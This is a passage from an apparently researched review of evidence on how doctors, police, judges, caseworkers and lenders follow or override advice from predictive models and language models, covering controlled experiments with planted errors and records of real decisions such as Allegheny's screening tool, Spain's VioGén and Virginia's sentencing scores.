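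The Markup checked forecasts against crime reports in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). Its reporters obtained 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software, later renamed Geolitica, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime in a small area during a police shift. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of that type that was later reported. The reporters counted only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols can't have made the forecasts wrong by deterring crimes. But the count also leaves out crimes that only a patrol would have discovered, as one would expect from feedback loops in police data.

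A success rate below 0.5% doesn't show that the software had drifted, or even that it did worse than chance, though it may well be too low to help a department decide where to send a patrol car. Serious crime is very rare in any one small area during a single shift. If a random area had a 0.1% chance of a burglary and the areas chosen by the software had a 0.4% chance, the software would be four times better than guesswork and still wrong 99.6% of the time. To find out whether the software had got worse, the reporters would have needed its success rate from an earlier period and the crime rate in both periods, because the success rate also falls when crime becomes rarer.

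A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used the forecasts often, if at all, and that it had dropped the software for that reason.

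## Controlled experiments on accepting wrong advice

The records of a deployed model rarely show what a professional would have decided without it. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the advice. In the standard design, researchers ask participants to judge cases with known correct answers and randomize whether the advice on each case is right or wrong. The same cases appear with both kinds of advice, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the advice. These experiments are the best source of estimates for c and w in the earlier formula, the shares of right and wrong advice that a person accepts.

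People who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Suppose doctors give the model's wrong answer in 50% of a set of cases when they can see it, and in 30% of the same cases when they work alone. Then w is 50%, but the advice accounts for only 20 percentage points of it. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need either a group that works without it or an answer from each participant before it appears, and some of the best-known experiments have neither.

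### A trial with AI-trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). The training covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

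Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives the planned marking scheme. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for their top diagnosis, and for sensible next steps.

Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some erroneous advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

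These averages understate the effect of errors on the cases that contained them, because half of the second group's cases had none. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, the 14-point average gap implies a gap of about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the rest, the gap on those cases was closer to 40 points among participants who did consult it. Both estimates are rough. For example, a doctor who spotted one error might have gone on to distrust good advice in other cases, and part of the average gap would then come from cases without errors.

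Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that this result is the ordinary effect of false information. A doctor who reads a wrong fact in a textbook or a colleague's notes will also tend to do worse, and few people would call that automation bias. The objection is strong because both groups in the trial received advice from a language model, one group good advice and the other partly bad advice. The trial therefore can't show whether doctors checked the bad advice less carefully because it came from a machine.

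A control group that received the same errors in the same words, but attributed to a human colleague, would show whether the machine source mattered. If this group did better than the doctors who thought the errors came from ChatGPT, the difference would measure automation bias. A further group with no advice would show whether doctors are better off with flawed advice than with none, which is a more practical question.

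Another trial by Qazi's team, which did have a group without AI, provides a hint on that last question. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi teaches, 58 physicians took part, and those with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. The doctors who received some erroneous advice in the other trial scored 73.3%, far higher than the 43% scored here without AI. But the two trials may have differed in their cases, participants and marking, so the comparison is only suggestive.

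The objection has limited bearing on whether a hospital can count on its doctors to catch a failing model, because the errors got through whatever the psychological reason. It matters more for the choice of remedy. If people generally believe what they read, a warning about machines will do little good, and a hospital would benefit from knowing this before paying for behavioural nudges. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* evaluated nudges of this kind in a later trial with 72 physicians.

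### Experience and explanations

An earlier experiment suggests that experience partly protects people from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

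| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the system worked well could not have told which of them would cope when it failed. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced readers got more than twice as many images right as the inexperienced, but their accuracy was still 36 points lower than with correct suggestions. BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. Therefore, w was at most 80% for the inexperienced readers and 54% for the very experienced.

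Every image in the mammography experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the same radiologists would have rated those 12 images without one. The three groups were also small, with 27 people in total. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, uses the term *signals* for studies that suggest a hypothesis for others to test. It puts simulated reading experiments in this category, along with trials that lack the comparison group their conclusion needs. That label seems about right for both the mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan.

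Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include an unaided baseline. They gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. This answers part of the objection to the Pakistani trial, because it shows that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. It still doesn't show that a machine misleads people more than a colleague would.

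Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. When the model was biased, the highlighted areas could be plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the problem. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations, about two points less than without them, and that difference could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a test for AI second opinions, also notes that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

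The biased models are the closest in these experiments to a model that has gone out of date. Distribution shift tends to cause repeated errors for one kind of patient rather than random errors, so a clinician might notice the pattern. Each clinician in this experiment saw only a handful of vignettes, which is too few to test fairly whether they would.

### Real errors instead of planted ones

Researchers who plant errors decide how plausible and how common those errors are. They can instead use a working model that makes its own mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their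 own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong.

The physicians were worse at telling right advice from wrong than the overall gain suggests. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. They therefore rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at nearly the same rate, a little over one time in three.

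Physicians gave up correct answers more often when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no cited source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have found an answer convincing for other reasons and then read the source generously. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that showing sources will let doctors catch a model's errors.

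Studies of this type divide by very different totals when they report the rate of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. In a trial reported by *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so they adopted a harmful error in 10% of the observations where the model was wrong. In Chanda's study, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 2.3% of all decisions, but in 35% of the decisions where they had been right and CORA wrong.

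The share of all decisions in which people accept wrong advice will rise as the model gets worse, even if nobody changes their habits, as in the earlier example of the invented reviewer. An institution worried about distribution shift should therefore measure the share of wrong predictions that people accept, because few errors in total may only mean that the model was good at the time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made little difference to how often the experts gave up a correct judgment, but it seemed to make their estimates worse when they did. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29.

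### Too little reliance

Other experiments have found that professionals can give good advice too little weight. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, so most would have improved by copying it, but on average their accuracy did not change. The radiologists moved towards the tool's assessment, but not far enough. In a companion experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode a tool that rated a statement 95% likely to be true.

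The radiologists' average combines two opposite effects. Confident predictions from the tool made them more accurate, while uncertain ones made them less accurate than they would have been without it. Moehring attributes this to radiologists treating the tool's assessment as a second, independent opinion, although both were looking at the same X-ray. An uncertain prediction then led them to shift away from a judgment that already accounted for most of the same evidence.

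Results with language models have been similarly disappointing. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access seem to have relied on the model too little, unlike the physicians in Pakistan, who relied on it too much, at least on three of their six cases.

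People are also poor judges of when a model has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was an improvement.

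In most of these experiments, people had a limited ability to tell right advice from wrong. Only a few experiments have examined whether people keep that ability when the model is given cases unlike those it was trained on.

### When the cases are unfamiliar to the model

Liu and colleagues created distribution shift in three tasks by excluding one kind of case from each model's training data. In the first two tasks, participants read a short profile of a defendant. They predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether the defendant would reoffend within two years in the other. The training data for these tasks excluded defendants younger than 25 or 26. In the third task, participants guessed which of five professions an online biography described, and the training data excluded biographies shorter than 281 characters.

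For each task, the researchers divided 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, into six groups of 216. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Three of the groups saw the model's predictions while judging. The table gives the accuracy of the model and of the participants who had no AI help at any stage. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy in the first two tasks.

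| Task | Cases | Model alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Familiar | 68.4% | 60.9% |
| Pretrial violation | Unfamiliar | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 65.5% | 60.0% |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | Familiar | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Profession | Unfamiliar | 76.6% | 68.4% |

In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less often with its wrong predictions about young defendants, in all six groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on cases that differ from its training data, which would be encouraging for human oversight.

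However, the same drop appeared among people who never saw a prediction and so had no advice to reject. Their own judgments matched the model's errors less often for young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop was statistically significant in only three groups, and two of them did not see predictions while judging. The drop is real, but most of it seems to come from how people's errors overlap with the model's, so it provides little evidence about vigilance.

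On young defendants in the pretrial task, participants who saw the model's predictions made the same wrong predictions as the model significantly more often than participants who had no help. The advice therefore led people into errors even on unfamiliar cases. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the advice probably led people to correct predictions about as often. The model was right only 55% of the time, so participants had little to gain from following or resisting it.

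In the profession task, by contrast, overall agreement was higher on the short, unfamiliar biographies, but by less than four points, and the rise was significant in only one of the six groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that participants felt less confident with so little text and turned to the model. Most of the extra agreement was with correct predictions, and agreement with wrong ones barely changed, so the rise should not be read as over-reliance.

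Participants given the most elaborate explanations could edit a defendant's profile and watch the prediction change. They found the AI's help more useful than other participants did, but they were no better at resisting wrong predictions, and in the pretrial task they agreed with wrong predictions the most. People with AI help did not significantly outperform the model alone on unfamiliar cases in any of the three tasks, even though the model was much easier to beat on those cases.

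Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance on models under covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases, in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that Chiang and Yin found people relied more on the model for unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues call this surprising and contrast it with the recidivism results.

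The findings may be compatible. An unfamiliar case can make the model look less trustworthy, but it can also make people less confident and so more likely to look for help. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. For example, a loan officer who has seen many self-employed applicants might distrust a model trained on few, while a colleague who has seen none might welcome any advice. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, and three tasks and one further experiment are too few to say which pattern is more common.

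The shift is also fairly easy to see in all these experiments. A participant can tell that a defendant is 20 or that a biography is two lines long, and might wonder whether the model can handle it. Concept shift may give no such clues. In the invented bank example, the model got worse while the applications stayed the same. If people struggle to adjust even with visible clues, there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better without them.

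### Judging a model without feedback

Lu and Yin ran three experiments to find out how people judge a model when the cases give no hint of how reliable it is and the outcomes are not yet known. Participants from Mechanical Turk used records of real speed-dating events to predict whether someone would want to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

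In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 cases that earlier participants had felt confident about, then ten that earlier participants had felt unsure about. Participants were not told whether any prediction was right. The researchers designed three models that were all 70% accurate on the first 20 cases but made different mistakes, so that their predictions matched people's own first answers 45%, 67% or 90% of the time. On the last ten cases, all three models gave identical predictions.

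In those last ten cases, people who had worked with the most agreeable model were more likely to abandon their own answer when the model disagreed. They differed from people who had worked with the least agreeable model by 0.49 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. They also thought their model was more accurate and competent, although all three models were equally accurate. They relied on it more even when it was wrong.

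It can be reasonable to judge a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with you. If a person is usually right when she feels sure, a model that often contradicts her on those cases is probably poor. The method fails when she and the model tend to make the same errors, as the loan officer and her model may. The radiologists made a related mistake when they treated the AI tool as an independent opinion.

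In the second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, they relied more on the more accurate model, by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect on their reliance.

This is encouraging as long as the figure is current. Lu and Yin's participants learned how the model had performed on the cases they had just seen, but a loan officer is more likely to hear how it performed in tests before launch. If she relies on that figure as the participants did, she may pay less attention to a growing number of disagreements with the model that could have warned her. This is a guess, since Lu and Yin did not test an outdated figure, but the experiment would be simple to run.

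The third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. The groups differed in how often they agreed with it, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants for whom the levels of agreement were comparable. Among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance by about 0.28 standard deviations. Among people who had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about, confident disagreement made no significant difference. A reviewer who sees many unfamiliar cases may therefore rely on a model just as much after it appears to make mistakes, but the effect was small and would be worth replicating before anyone bases a policy on it.

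### From vignettes and online tasks to practice

These experiments are good evidence that advice can cause mistakes. The main comparisons were randomized, so the results don't depend on assumptions about why some people used a model and others did not, as an analysis of an institution's records would. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often such mistakes happen at work.

The paid online participants had little expertise to help them overrule a model. Those who assessed young defendants unaided were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants don't represent judges. Lu and Yin chose speed dating partly because it requires no specialist knowledge. The stakes were also small, with Lu and Yin paying a $1 bonus if one randomly chosen prediction was correct. Participants also spent little time on each decision.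 The median participant in Liu's study finished the task in under ten minutes, less than half a minute per case. A judge has more time and knowledge, and may also have reasons to follow or ignore a model that online tasks don't reproduce, such as the prospect of blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

The experiments with doctors avoid the problem of expertise, but vignettes remove many of the ways doctors normally discover errors, such as examining the patient, repeating a test or seeing how the patient is doing the next morning. Vignettes also remove the interruptions and the long list of other patients that might stop doctors from checking. The first omission could make doctors accept wrong advice more often than they would in practice, and the second could make them accept it less often. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence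 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static text vignettes or structured tasks, and very little comes from live consultations.

The frequency of errors is also unrealistic. One group in Pakistan encountered an error in half of its cases, whereas the pathologists with a working model encountered one in about every 44 cases. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, while attention may lapse when errors are rare, as the research on complacency would predict. So w could well be higher on a ward than in a trial where the errors all occur within an hour.

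An hour is also too short to show what happens as a model slowly gets worse. None of these experiments followed the same people for months while a model's accuracy declined and outcomes arrived late, which is the loan officer's situation. Records of real decisions cover such periods, but nobody randomized whether the advice in them was right or wrong.

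## Records of real decisions: when officials follow or override a model

A software fault once gave staff wrong advice about real cases, which no institution would do deliberately when the cases involve children or crime victims. Researchers could later work out what the advice should have been, so this is the closest that the records of real decisions come to the experiments.

### A fault in a child-welfare hotline

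Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones social workers should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each call from 1 to 20. For each child, one model estimates the risk of another call about the child, and a second estimates the risk that the county will remove the child from home. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the family. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

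After the launch, it emerged that the database queries feeding the models had been returning zeros for some facts about families, so a family with a long history of contact with the county could seem to have little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch. They left out calls the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

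| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |

In the first two rows, workers investigated the calls whose risk the tool had understated about twice as often as the others. Had they simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

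It is much less clear that workers corrected inflated scores. Below the top of the scale, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. At the top, they investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations would have happened without the label, but the number is unknown because De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault for calls from before the launch.

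The workers took the tool into account. Before the launch they investigated 58% of the calls that would have warranted the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. Later investigations supported their judgment. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

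However, a false zero could only change the record of a family with some history to record, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than others with the same displayed score. Workers could look up those histories in the county's data system, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason they did so well. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which won't be true of staff hired later.

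Allegheny is therefore an encouraging example of how people handle a broken data feed, but weak evidence of how they handle concept shift. If a family's history had come to imply a different level of risk, workers would have seen the same history in the data system that the model was using. They could have recognized a wrong score only from the call itself and their own experience.

### Risk levels for partner violence in Spain

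Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer completes a form about the violence, the man and the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that determines how the police protect her. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules, police have made more than 7.1 million assessments since July 2007. The formula and its cut-offs do not update automatically as new cases come in, so they can go out of date like any other model unless someone revises them.

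*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the Spanish algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the computed risk level in 95% of cases. A summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database describes VioGén as automated in practice, with little and inconsistent human oversight, and adds that officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked.

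The 95% is probably an old figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study, so both reports may well be repeating the same measurement. Eticas had offered the government a free internal audit, but the audit never took place, so Eticas had to reverse-engineer the system from outside. Eticas also interviewed women who had been through the process. 80% of them reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score, though Eticas acknowledges that its sample was not representative.

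The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a case in which officers accepted VioGén's risk rating. Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. She went home, and her husband later killed her. The case shows how much can depend on one rating, but it can't show how often officers accept wrong ratings. The same limit applies to the wrongful arrests that have followed false face-recognition matches.

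In another case, the officers were wrong to override the system. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 ruling in which Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, held the interior ministry responsible for failing to protect a woman properly. She had reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. VioGén computed a low risk, and the officers reduced it to "no apreciado" (no risk detected) without enquiring further. Counting overrides as evidence that human oversight works would include this mistake.

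Spain has since changed both the software and the rules. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) links the overhaul to scrutiny of how well the system worked. VioGén-2 went into use in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). Officers may now raise the computed level if they have evidence that the form does not capture, but the protocol does not let them lower it. It also abolishes the "no apreciado" level, making "low" the lowest rating, partly because some women rated "no apreciado" later suffered serious assaults.

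These changes rule out a repeat of the error in the 2020 case, but they do less in a case like Hemid's, where officers accepted a low rating. The protocol does tell officers to check what they learn against several sources and to leave as few answers as possible marked "not known". It also requires regular reassessment, within 72 hours for a woman rated at extreme risk. But a woman wrongly rated at low risk, with no court order in force, could wait up to 90 days for her next review.

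### Risk scores among other priorities

*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) examines a mid-sized English police force that scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The score is the person's estimated risk of reoffending multiplied by the harm of their past offences, which is measured in points (for example, 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary). In interviews in 2018, officers said they checked the scores against case files and weighed them against other priorities and the staff available. They also filtered the database by their own criteria and defended priorities that the scores did not reflect.

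Officers had a reason to pay attention to the scores even when they doubted them, because they feared being blamed if they had not used a score and the person then committed a serious crime. Marciniak interviewed only seven officers, whom a manager had picked from among the software's keenest users. Such users might defer to the scores more than their colleagues do, or might better understand the scores' flaws. What people say about their decisions can also differ from what they do, so these interviews don't contradict the Spanish figure. They do show that a score can influence which people the police consider without determining what the police do about them.

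### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

American judges have often departed from risk tools. A 2011 Kentucky law, HB 463, made a risk assessment part of every bail decision. Judges could override the assessment's recommendation but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

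Judges in Kentucky overrode the tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones, and a racial gap in releases at that risk level appeared after the law took effect. Part of the statewide gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Letting judges override a model may therefore correct some of its errors but also add bias.

The more detailed evidence comes from Virginia, which in July 2002 introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. The score predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years. People who score below a cut-off are recommended for "diversion", which means probation or another alternative to jail, or in some cases jail instead of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment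 in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

They measured the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups are alike in age, criminal record and other respects, so any jump in sentences at the cut-off should come from the recommendation. Defendants just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Overall incarceration did not fall, because harsher treatment of high-scoring defendants offset leniency towards low-scoring ones. Reoffending did not fall either.

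Age explains many of the overrides. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only nine. Courts have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants; the actual rise was four points. These judges may well have agreed that a young defendant was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was wrong, so their overrides are weak evidence of whether they could spot a bad prediction.

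Judges can also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders was meant only to permit longer sentences, yet people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter after Virginia introduced it. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the person reoffended. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, likewise found from interviews in four large US criminal courts that judges used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

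Use of the scores in Virginia seemed to decline over time, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. This decline does not appear in the abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), so it probably deserves less weight than the result at the cut-off. Still, it is consistent with the fading effect in Kentucky. Deference seems to have shrunk in both states, whereas people who worry about automation bias often expect it to grow as users get used to a system.

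Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that when a pretrial tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. If such a tool became outdated, the harm to defendants would depend heavily on which judge they faced.

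Maryland's courts had an accident similar to Allegheny's when officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that for violent offences judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and to discount those that were too high. The hotline workers did roughly the opposite, correcting scores that were too low more than those that were too high. One possible reason is that hotline workers fear missing a child in danger, while judges may be reluctant to impose unusually long sentences. If so, an institution should expect its staff to catch a model's errors mainly in one direction, which will depend on the job.

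### Letting lenders adjust the model

None of these institutions randomized whether officials could override the model. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) did so in *Machine + Man*, a field experiment with firms that supply goods to other businesses on credit and use a model to help set each customer's credit limit. A randomly chosen group of lenders received a slider for adjusting the model's recommendation. This group had better credit outcomes, which suggests that the lenders had useful information about their customers that the model lacked.

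This is the kind of soft information that subprime mortgage lenders stopped collecting when they began to sell their loans. A supplier that deals with a customer every month may have plenty of it, while a bank that receives an online application from a stranger has very little. The experiment is good evidence that discretion can help when the lender knows the customer that well. But it measured the average effect of allowing adjustments, so we can't tell from it how many of the model's wrong recommendations the lenders accepted.

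### What an agreement rate leaves out

The 95% agreement rate for VioGén doesn't alone show that officers defer to the computer. Suppose two police forces use a tool that rates each case as dangerous or not. In each force, the tool rates 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and officers keep its rating 95% of the time.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings kept | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong ratings overridden | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
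| Right ratings overridden | 0 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Final ratings that are correct | 950 | 850 |

Officers in the two forces agree with the tool equally often, but those in Force A catch half of its errors and add none of their own, while those in Force B catch none and override some of its correct advice. Force B's decisions are therefore less accurate than the tool's advice. In the earlier formula, w (the share of wrong advice that people accept) is 50% in Force A and 100% in Force B.

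As in the experiments, even a w of 100% would not prove that the tool had misled anyone, because the officers in Force B might have made the same mistakes without it. The force could find out by recording each officer's own rating before showing the computed one. If most of the mistakes were the officers' own, the remedy would be better training or better information about the cases.

In Virginia, judges agreed with the tool's recommendation to divert defendants far more often than it seems to have influenced them. They followed the recommendation in 44% of cases, but at the cut-off it changed the chance of incarceration by only 6 percentage points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because diversion can mean a shorter stay in jail and the second figure applies only to defendants near the cut-off. Still, they suggest that many of the defendants whom judges diverted would have avoided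 jail or prison without the tool.

Agreement rates can also hide disagreement. Marciniak cites earlier research in which staff who supervised offenders chose their answers on a risk form so that the score would match their own opinion. The records would show them agreeing with the tool when they had overruled it. An officer filling in VioGén's form could do the same. Under the new Spanish protocol, an officer who thinks a risk level is too high has to keep it, and the records will show this as agreement too.

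To separate good overrides from bad ones, an institution also needs to know how the overridden cases turned out, but the decision often affects the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and the police protect her, she may be safe because the officer overestimated the danger or because the protection worked. In Allegheny, one measure was whether a family was offered services after an investigation, so it is missing for every call that workers turned away. Overrides towards leniency are easier to check. If a judge releases someone whom the tool rated as high-risk, the court can see whether the police arrest that person again, though it may have to wait years.

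An institution could learn more by hiding the score in a small random share of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when staff can see it. This would be hard to justify where a missing warning might lead to a death, but easier for small loans or minor charges. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether staff were relying on the model more or less as it aged, which a single agreement rate can't show.

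### Where the records clash with the experiments

In the experiments, wrong advice made doctors considerably less accurate, and many radiologists followed wrong suggestions. In Allegheny, call workers largely corrected scores that were too low, and Virginia's judges rejected most recommendations for diversion, whether right or wrong. These two records appear to contradict the view that people defer to machines. The Spanish figure seems consistent with the experiments, but it is an agreement rate, so it can't show whether officials deferred to the model or reached the same judgment independently.

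De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a disease or an engine fault, while research on people who ignore algorithms mostly concerns forecasts of what someone will do, as in bail and child welfare. The type of task may partly explain why people follow some models and ignore others, but it can't fully explain it, because people also follow some forecasts, including VioGén's. In Liu's online experiment, the model's predictions led people to misjudge whether young defendants would violate the terms of their release.

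These settings also differ in capacity. Allegheny County investigates as many calls as its resources allow, and the overall rate did not change when the county introduced the tool. Workers had to turn away more than half of the calls in the study whatever the scores were, so some of their apparent scepticism about high scores may have been due to a shortage of investigators. A doctor in an experiment can accept every suggestion without using up limited resources. Keeping the computed level is also easy for a Spanish officer, while raising it commits the police to more protective work.

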